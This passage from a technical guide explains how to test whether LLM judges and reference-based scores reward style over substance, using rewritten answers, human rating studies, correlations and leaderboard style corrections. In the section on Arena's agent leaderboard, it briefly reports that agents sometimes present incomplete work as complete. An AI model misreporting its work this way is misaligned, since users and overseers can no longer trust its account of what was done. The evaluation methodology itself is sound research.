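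The judges differed more on the 245 questions that at least one of them had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right answer both with and without padding 84.7% of the time, compared with 20.4% for GPT-4o. Padding isn't the only reason for GPT-4o's low figure, because the model preferred the right answer to one with an invented fact only 40.5% of the time on this set. Choosing questions by the judges' mistakes also makes all the judges look worse than they are.

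Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which caught invented facts 92.4% of the time on these questions, caught missing conditions only 59.2% of the time. An answer with something missing still reads smoothly, so the text contains no sign of the error. The polishing apparently applied to both answers in a pair. If so, this test never compared a plain right answer with a polished wrong one.

Style doesn't explain all of judge models' mistakes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 students' math solutions that a judge model had misscored by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning the same. The judge's scores were still off by at least two points for 88.9% of the rewritten solutions. Errors selected for being large usually shrink a little on a second marking even without a rewrite, so this is fairly strong evidence that the judge had trouble with the students' reasoning rather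 than their presentation.

### Replacing the reference answer

Most of these experiments measure a judge's general preference for markdown, length or citations. They don't measure how a particular reference answer affects the score, because Yin, Soumik, Li and their colleagues gave the judge no reference in these comparisons, and Gao and colleagues don't mention one. A reference might weaken these preferences by showing the judge which facts are correct, or it might lead the judge to also reward answers written in the reference's style.

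An evaluator can find out by keeping the four versions and replacing the reference with an equally correct one in the other manner. Suppose the first reference is formal and the second is plain. Let t be the judge's general taste for formal answers and r the reward for resembling the reference. Then

lead of formal answers with the formal reference = t + r

lead of formal answers with the plain reference = t − r

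If the first lead is 21.5 points, as in the invented example, and the second is 5.5, then t is 13.5 and r is 8, so more than half of the style effect would remain even if the judge ignored the reference's style. New references would help less than a prompt that tells the judge to ignore formality.

The evaluator can make the same replacement of references when scoring real outputs, to test whether style match affects the ranking. The evaluator scores every system against both sets of references and counts the pairs of systems whose order changes. Some close pairs would switch order with any new references, so the test also needs a third set, written by different people in the style of the first. Ten systems, for example, make 45 pairs. If the third set reverses three of them and the set in the other style reverses nine, the change of style probably accounts for about six of the nine.

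A changed ranking can be an improvement, as it was when Freitag and colleagues switched to paraphrased references. The count shows only that the ranking depends on which references the evaluator used.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested how adding a reference answer affects judge models' marks, but they did not vary the reference's style. Five judges marked about 4,800 answers from 1 to 5, first with no reference and then with one labelled as worth 5. Between 35% and 49% of the marks changed, depending on the judge and the dataset.

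Cosmetic edits to the prompt also changed marks. Reordering the rubric or relabelling the scores changed 16% to 25% of GPT-4o's marks on the same answers, compared with 46% for adding a reference. For Qwen3 8B, the smallest judge, listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 changed 46% of marks on one dataset, while adding a reference changed 36%. A count of changed marks therefore means little unless it is compared with the number changed by cosmetic edits.

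### Scoring a second writer's answers

Another test, which needs no rewriting, is to have a second person answer the same questions from the same facts without seeing the first writer's references or any system outputs. Blind raters confirm that these answers are sound, and the evaluator then scores them against the first writer's references as if a system had produced them. This measures the score a good answer gets when nobody has tried to match the reference.

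A second writer might answer the backup question with "No, it failed. The disk was full." This answer scores a word-overlap F1 of 37, less than half the 80 for the wrong answer written in the reference's style.

A low score for the second writer is worrying when systems score well above it and raters don't think their answers are any better. Suppose a system averages 74 and the second writer 58, but blind raters judge the two equally good. The system is then gaining points for something the raters don't value, probably its resemblance to the reference. Yim and colleagues found this pattern with BLEU when they scored expert answers they had held out. A low score alone isn't a problem, because the scale may be compressed, as it is when the second writer averages 28 and every system falls between 20 and 30.

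Several second writers are better than one. Swapping the roles and scoring the first writer against the second also helps, since one writer's references may be longer or more detailed.

### How these tests go wrong

Rewriting an answer's style can change what it claims. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how language models alter the certainty of a text when they paraphrase it or turn it into news copy. If the rewriting model drops a "probably", it is reasonable for the judge to score the two versions differently.

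The rewriting model may also leave traces of its own style. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing the models that score answers during training, has a language model rewrite a text and then reverse the change with a second rewrite. If the scores don't return to their original values, the rewriting changed something besides the intended feature. The evaluator can also pass all four versions through the same model, so that any trace appears in each.

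Removing a style from an answer is harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a separate language model rated direct rewrites 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one. Versions meant to differ from the reference in style may therefore keep some of its style, which would make the effect of style look smaller than it is.

Fixed templates avoid some of this. For four of its seven kinds of bias, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) adds framing around an answer without changing the answer. But a template can also change the content. In an example from *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the template inserts either the right or the wrong answer to an ethics question into a sentence that ends "regardless of its consequences". The wrong answer is that an action is permissible only because of its effects, so the finished sentence contradicts itself, and a judge could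 reject it without knowing any ethics.

Errors deliberately included in a test can have flaws that statistics don't reveal. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test in which a language model wrote the wrong answers in Turkish. A length limit intended for the judges' one-word verdicts also applied to these answers and cut many of them off after a few words. One judge then chose the right answer about 64% of the time in Turkish, compared with 96% in English. The gap appeared with 50 questions and again with 500, but disappeared once the limit was corrected.

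Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers, and recommends reading 15 to 20 from each condition before calculating anything. Direct substitutions, such as replacing "disk was full" with "network was down", are easier to check because a program can confirm that only those words changed. In Ballı's trial on 50 sentences, such a check caught all 20 edits that had failed to change anything.

Wrong answers can also be too easy or too hard to spot. If they are all obviously wrong, like an off-topic answer about the weather, the content effect will be huge and the score will pass. If the errors are so subtle that experts miss them, the content effect will be close to zero even for a good judge. Li, Liu and colleagues found that wrong answers written by Claude were up to 40 percentage points harder for the judges than GPT-4o's, even when the errors had been rated equally subtle. A content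 effect of 12.5 therefore applies only to the judge and the set of errors tested. Taking the errors and styles from real outputs makes the comparison of the two effects more realistic.

The last difficulty is that some features of style are part of the quality the score is meant to measure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to answers that expressed certainty or doubt, with a larger penalty for doubt. This is a fault if the doubt was justified, but a judge can fairly prefer an answer that states a well-established fact plainly to one that hedges it. One of the correct answers in Yin and colleagues' test denies that a vaccine causes autism and then adds "not totally sure though", which understates the evidence. The evaluator should therefore vary only features that the specification lists as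 irrelevant.

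## Comparing a score with independent human ratings

Rewritten answers can show that a score responds to style, but not whether systems that score well give better answers. To test that, an evaluator needs real outputs from those systems and independent ratings, made by people who haven't seen the reference answers.

### Designing the rating study

The evaluator draws a random sample of the test's prompts and collects an answer to each from every system in the study. The systems should write in noticeably different ways, because if they all sound like the reference answers, style match hardly varies and the evaluator can't measure how much it affects the score. Useful choices include a system whose outputs no reference writer has read, one that answers as briefly as Answer A, and one prompted to avoid the usual courtesies.

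Raters then see the question, the facts and the unlabelled answer. For the backup question, the facts are the log.

Different people should rate different qualities, because judging one quality affects how people judge another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check answers for ten types of error and a second group rate the same answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. The first group also rated overall quality, and their ratings followed the listed errors more closely than the second group's did. The checklist also changed the ranking of the five sources of answers. Human-written references ranked third among raters without the checklist but last, by a hundredth of a point, among raters with it.

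Asking one rater several separate questions doesn't fully separate the qualities either. In the same study, raters saw some answers paired with the wrong prompt. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but no less true, and raters were instructed to judge factual errors regardless of the prompt. They still marked more factual errors in these answers, probably because they had already decided the answers were bad.

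At least three people should rate each answer, and the evaluator should report how well the raters agree on each quality. Hosking and colleagues used a chance-corrected measure similar to κ and found agreement of 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request, but only 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors, which take work to check.

Raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement can give different impressions of the same ratings. In *Play Favorites*, an Amazon study by Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), three trained raters marked 5,364 answers by nine language models on six qualities. All three gave the same mark 81% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, averaged only 0.28. Both figures can be right, because raters who give most answers the same mark will often agree by chance. If two raters each pass 95% of answers, they will agree on 90.5%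 by chance, so agreeing on 92% gives a κ of only 0.16. The evaluator should report both kinds of figure and make sure the sample contains some bad answers.

Noisy ratings also limit how high any correlation with them can go. Let ρ be the reliability of a single rater's marks, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between answers. The average of k raters then has reliability

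kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.4, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.67. Even a perfect score would correlate with that average at only about 0.82, the square root of 0.67, so an observed correlation of 0.50 is somewhat better than it looks when compared with 1.

### Correlating by answer and by system

Suppose the score and the quality ratings do correlate at 0.50, over 100 answers. To get an interval, the evaluator converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

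z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

Here z is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.102. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to a correlation gives a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.63. With 100 answers, the evaluator therefore can't tell whether the score is a weak guide to quality or a fairly good one.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If ten systems each answered the same ten questions, the 100 answers cover only ten questions, and the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. Resampling whole questions, as in the bootstrap for rewritten answers, accounts for this.

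To compare answers, the evaluator correlates scores with human ratings across systems within each question, then averages the correlations so that hard questions don't distort the comparison. To compare systems, the evaluator averages each system's scores and ratings over all questions, then correlates the averages. The correlation across systems is usually much higher because averaging reduces noise, but it is less precise because each system provides only one data point. With ten systems, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.98.

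A wide spread of systems inflates both. Suppose the score equals quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation is then

r = σ / √(σ² + 10²)

where σ is the standard deviation of quality. If the study runs from very weak systems to very strong ones and σ is 20, r is 0.89. If it includes only the leading systems and σ is 5, r is 0.45. The scoring rule is identical in both studies. An evaluator who adds a few hopeless systems can make almost any score look valid, so the correlation worth reporting is the one among systems that somebody might actually choose between.

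### Holding style match constant

A correlation of 0.50 between the score and human quality ratings could arise because the score measures quality, or because it measures style match and good answers happen to sound like the reference answers. To tell which, the evaluator needs another group of people to rate how closely each answer matches the style of the reference answers. These people have to see the reference answers, so they can't also rate quality independently of them.

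Suppose the three correlations are as follows:

- score and quality: 0.50
- score and style match: 0.70
- quality and style match: 0.60

The partial correlation estimates how closely score and quality go together among answers with equal style match:

(0.50 − 0.70 × 0.60) / √[(1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.60²)] = 0.08 / 0.571 = 0.14

Most of the original correlation between score and quality disappears when style match is held constant. When quality is held constant instead, the correlation between score and style match is 0.58. If the score is modeled as a weighted sum of quality and style match, with all three measured in standard deviations, quality has a weight of 0.125 and style match has a weight of 0.625.

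This result suggests that when two answers resemble the reference equally in style, a higher score is only weak evidence of a better answer. Comparing systems with different styles is also risky, because most of the difference in their scores could come from style. But with 100 answers, the partial correlation of 0.14 has a confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.33. Distinguishing a correlation of that size from zero would take roughly 200 answers.

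Some quality comes through style, so this result doesn't show that the score is useless or that only 14% of it is quality. If an answer is easier to follow because it starts with what happened to the backup, as the reference answer does, holding style match constant removes that benefit along with the empty courtesies. The calculation would then make a good score look bad. Having people rate style match only on features that the specification lists as irrelevant, such as the wording of the opening, would limit this problem.

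Errors in the ratings matter more here than in a simple correlation. If the style ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the other two measures are perfect, correcting for the noise changes the correlation from 0.14 to about −0.05. If only the quality ratings have that noise, it becomes 0.17. Because the rating study gives only correlations, the two-by-two test, which changes style and content separately, is better evidence of what causes the score to change. The rating study shows whether the problem matters for the outputs systems produce in practice.

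### Several qualities, several methods

Psychologists have a more general way to check whether a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure or just the method used to measure it. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several qualities by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

In the invented example below, independent raters and a judge model that sees the reference answer each rate answers for correctness and clarity.

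| | Judge: correctness | Judge: clarity | People: correctness | People: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correctness | – | | | |
| Judge: clarity | 0.80 | – | | |
| People: correctness | 0.35 | 0.28 | – | |
| People: clarity | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 | – |

The judge's marks correlate with the human ratings at 0.35 for correctness and 0.40 for clarity. These should be among the highest correlations in the table, since each pair is supposed to measure the same quality. But the judge's marks for two different qualities, correctness and clarity, correlate with each other at 0.80, so the judge's marks depend heavily on the scoring method. The judge probably formed one general impression, perhaps of how much the answer resembles the reference, and based both marks on it.

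Correct answers may tend to be clearer, which would explain some of the 0.80 correlation. But the human raters' marks for the two qualities correlate at only 0.30, so a real connection is unlikely to explain most of it. If the human marks also correlated at 0.80, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the qualities go together or whether general impressions of the answers had influenced both sets of marks.

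A similarity score doesn't fit properly in this table because it gives one number for all qualities, but the evaluator can still correlate that number with human ratings of each quality. If BLEU correlates more strongly with ratings of tone than with ratings of correctness, nobody should report it as a measure of correctness.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had people and a judge model rate 200 short stories for creativity and ten related qualities. People had written half of the stories, and language models had written the other half. On the human-written stories, people's ratings of each quality correlated only weakly with the judge model's ratings of the same quality. Kendall correlations ranged from 0.01 for surprise to 0.31 for elaboration, with 0.23 for creativity.

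Human raters' creativity marks correlated mainly with novelty, originality and surprise. The judge's creativity marks correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise, so they seem to measure something closer to detail. The judge also gave every AI-written story full marks for creativity, while people rated the AI stories 3.27 out of 5 and the human ones 3.16, a difference that could easily be chance.

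The judge had no reference answers, and marks bunched at the top of a scale leave little variation to correlate. The low figures may therefore not apply to a judge that marks factual answers against a reference. The study still shows that the same label can mean different things in two methods.

### When raters are swayed by manner

All of these calculations treat human ratings as a standard, but people also respond to style. Hosking and colleagues tested this in their main experiment with news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, then compared the factual errors crowdworkers marked with those the researchers found in a sample of the same material.

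| Instruction to the model | Answers marked wrong by crowdworkers | Answers marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate of the three, while the researchers thought they were the least. The crowdworkers reported errors in cautious answers at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive answers at less than a tenth of it. Telling people to check facts is evidently not enough, since the crowdworkers had instructions to look them up on Wikipedia or Google.

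The researchers sampled about 60 answers per instruction, and fewer remained after they excluded refusals, so their own three percentages are rough. The researchers also weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis. Sampling error could explain the gap between the two counts for cautious answers, but it is unlikely to explain the much larger gaps in the other two rows.

In the same study, ratings of assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. This may be partly because better answers sound more confident. In their overall ratings, raters also gave little weight to factual errors compared with refusals, although factual errors, unlike refusals, hurt users who believe the answer.

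That experiment used models from 2023. Later work suggests a similar effect but doesn't repeat the experiment. In *Plausibility as Failure*, for example, evaluators came to reward dense answers with many references. People aren't always fooled, though. Tutone and colleagues' raters gave AI-written stories significantly higher marks on only two of 11 qualities, while the judge model favoured them on all 11. It is still uncertain how much assertiveness sways trained raters reading the output of 2026 models.

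High agreement between raters doesn't rule out a shared bias. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, points out that annotators may all agree and all be mistaken. If all the raters trust a confident tone, for example, they will agree closely. This matters for reference-based scores because reference writers and raters may share an idea of how a good assistant sounds. A score could then agree with independent raters partly because both reward the same style.

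### Facts, task success and later outcomes

Some checks don't depend on whether anybody likes the answer. The simplest is to split an answer into separate claims and have someone verify each one. For example, they can check "I checked the backup" against the agent's activity record and "it did complete last night" against the backup log. Paying people for their time and asking them to attach evidence for each verdict should prevent much of the skimming that Hosking and colleagues' figures suggest.

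When a system carries out a task as well as writing, a program can test the result. If an agent has to rerun the backup, the program can restore a file from the new copy and compare it with the original, and the agent's tone doesn't affect the comparison. This only works for tasks with an end state that a program can check, so it is little help in judging an answer that explains why the disk filled up.

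The most direct test of an answer's quality is what happens to users afterwards. A company could randomly assign users with failed backups to one of two AI systems and count how many have a working backup the next day. Style affects the result of this test only if it changes what users do. For example, if a gentle explanation persuades more people to free up disk space than a blunt one, more of them will have a backup.

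However, outcomes depend on more than the answer. Some users will fix the disk despite a wrong answer, and others will ignore a right one. If one system leads to a working backup 80% of the time and another 85%, the company needs about 900 users per system for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Few evaluators can run a study that large for every version, but they could run one occasionally to check the cheaper score.

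Public leaderboards have started to use measures of this kind. In June 2026, Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, introduced a ranking of AI agents that doesn't use votes between two answers. Arena randomly assigns models to real users' sessions and estimates each model's effect on five signals. Two of the original signals come from the software environment: how quickly an agent recovers from a failed command, and whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. The other three depend on users pressing an approval button, praising or complaining, and accepting a correction. These three still reflect people's reactions, and a user may approve work that looks finished but isn't. Arena reports that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete.

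Outcome measures need validating too. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the signal for responding to corrections originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got things right the first time earned none. Arena changed this calculation in September 2026, and in October it changed the signal for failed commands, which had also ignored sessions where nothing went wrong. The new version of that signal uses a judge model to decide which failures were the agent's fault, so part of the old problem returns.

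An evaluator can use verified facts alongside the score and human ratings, as a third method in Campbell and Fiske's table. If the score agrees with people's ratings of correctness but not with the verified facts, the score and the ratings probably reflect the same preferences.

### Adjusting scores for length and layout

Instead of replacing a biased score, an evaluator can try to estimate the bias and subtract it. The best-known example is from 2024. AlpacaEval was a test of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and it favoured longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled the chance that an answer beats the baseline as

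P(win) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(length gap / its standard deviation) + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The first term is the model's general strength, φ measures how much extra length helps, and the last term allows for instructions that suit some models better. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length doesn't count for much more than a large one. After fitting the equation, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rates, as if each answer had been as long as the baseline's.

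They tested the correction by telling models to be brief or detailed. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline.

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be as concise as possible | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The correction removed most of the advantage that detailed answers had. Concise answers still lost more often than they won, perhaps because they left out something useful. Across 38 models, the scores' correlation with the ranking by Chatbot Arena's users rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and those users may also like long answers.

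Arena applies a similar idea to human votes in its own rankings. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the ranking model: length, which mattered most, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

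Leaderboards still use the adjustment, though its form varies between them. Arena's *FAQ* describes it as an extension of the standard ranking model. In August 2025, Arena made the unadjusted model the default for ranking search systems, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, it added two new corrections to several rankings, one for users' tendency to prefer the answer on the left and one for the advantage a model gets when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also examines the effect of style control on its leaderboard.

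These corrections have the same weakness as the partial correlation. They estimate the effect of length from cases where a model wrote more or less than usual. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the correction will remove some of that quality along with the length bias. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where showing the steps could make an answer both longer and better. An evaluator could correct a reference-based score for style match in the same way, but without a separate measure of quality, the correction might remove whatever the reference writers and the best systems both do well.

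### Estimating a judge's bias from human ratings

The method in *Play Favorites* supplies that separate measure. Spiliopoulou and colleagues wanted to know whether judge models favour their own answers. A judge that gives its own answers the highest marks may simply write the best answers, so they included the human ratings in the equation:

judge's mark = constant + β × human rating + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a related model wrote it) + error

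Each judge has its own constant, which allows for lenient judges, and each of the six qualities has a similar adjustment. β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings. γ is the bonus for the judge's own answers, and λ is the bonus for answers by other models from the same developer. In one of the paper's simulated examples, where β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, an answer that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did.

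In the real data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, and judges from both families favoured related models. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The biases were small, but so were the differences between systems. The scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the bonus, so the bias could change which of the two ranked first.

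Longer answers got higher marks from the judges, but the association effectively disappeared once the equation included the human ratings. This could mean that longer answers were better or that people and judges liked length equally, and the data don't show which. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes people and judges share such preferences. They got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with marks from judges in other model families, which eases concerns about noise more than concerns about preferences that all the models share.

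The same equation could measure the bias at issue with reference answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues say the approach works for other biases if some answers are free of them. Let system A be the one whose outputs the reference writers read or edited. The evaluator fits

score = constant + β × independent rating + g (if system A wrote the answer) + error

and g estimates how many points A gains beyond what its quality explains. Subtracting g from A's scores gives a fairer comparison. With only one such system, g would also include any other reason the score favours A, so it would be better to have several systems whose outputs writers saw and several whose outputs they didn't.

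Noisy ratings can make a fair score look biased. Suppose A is ten points better than the others and the score is fair. If the reliability of the ratings within each group of answers is 0.5, the estimate of β will be about half its true value, so only five of A's ten points will be attributed to quality and the other five will appear as bias. More raters per answer would reduce this error.

Adding raters won't help if A's manner raises their ratings as much as it raises the score. The ratings would already include the bonus, so g would be too small or even zero. To check for this, the evaluator can refit the equation on a subsample, using verified correctness in place of the ratings. If g rises clearly above zero, either the raters were giving A credit for its manner or A's answers have a real merit that a check of the facts leaves out. The quickest way to find out which is to read the answers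 where the ratings and verified correctness disagree most.
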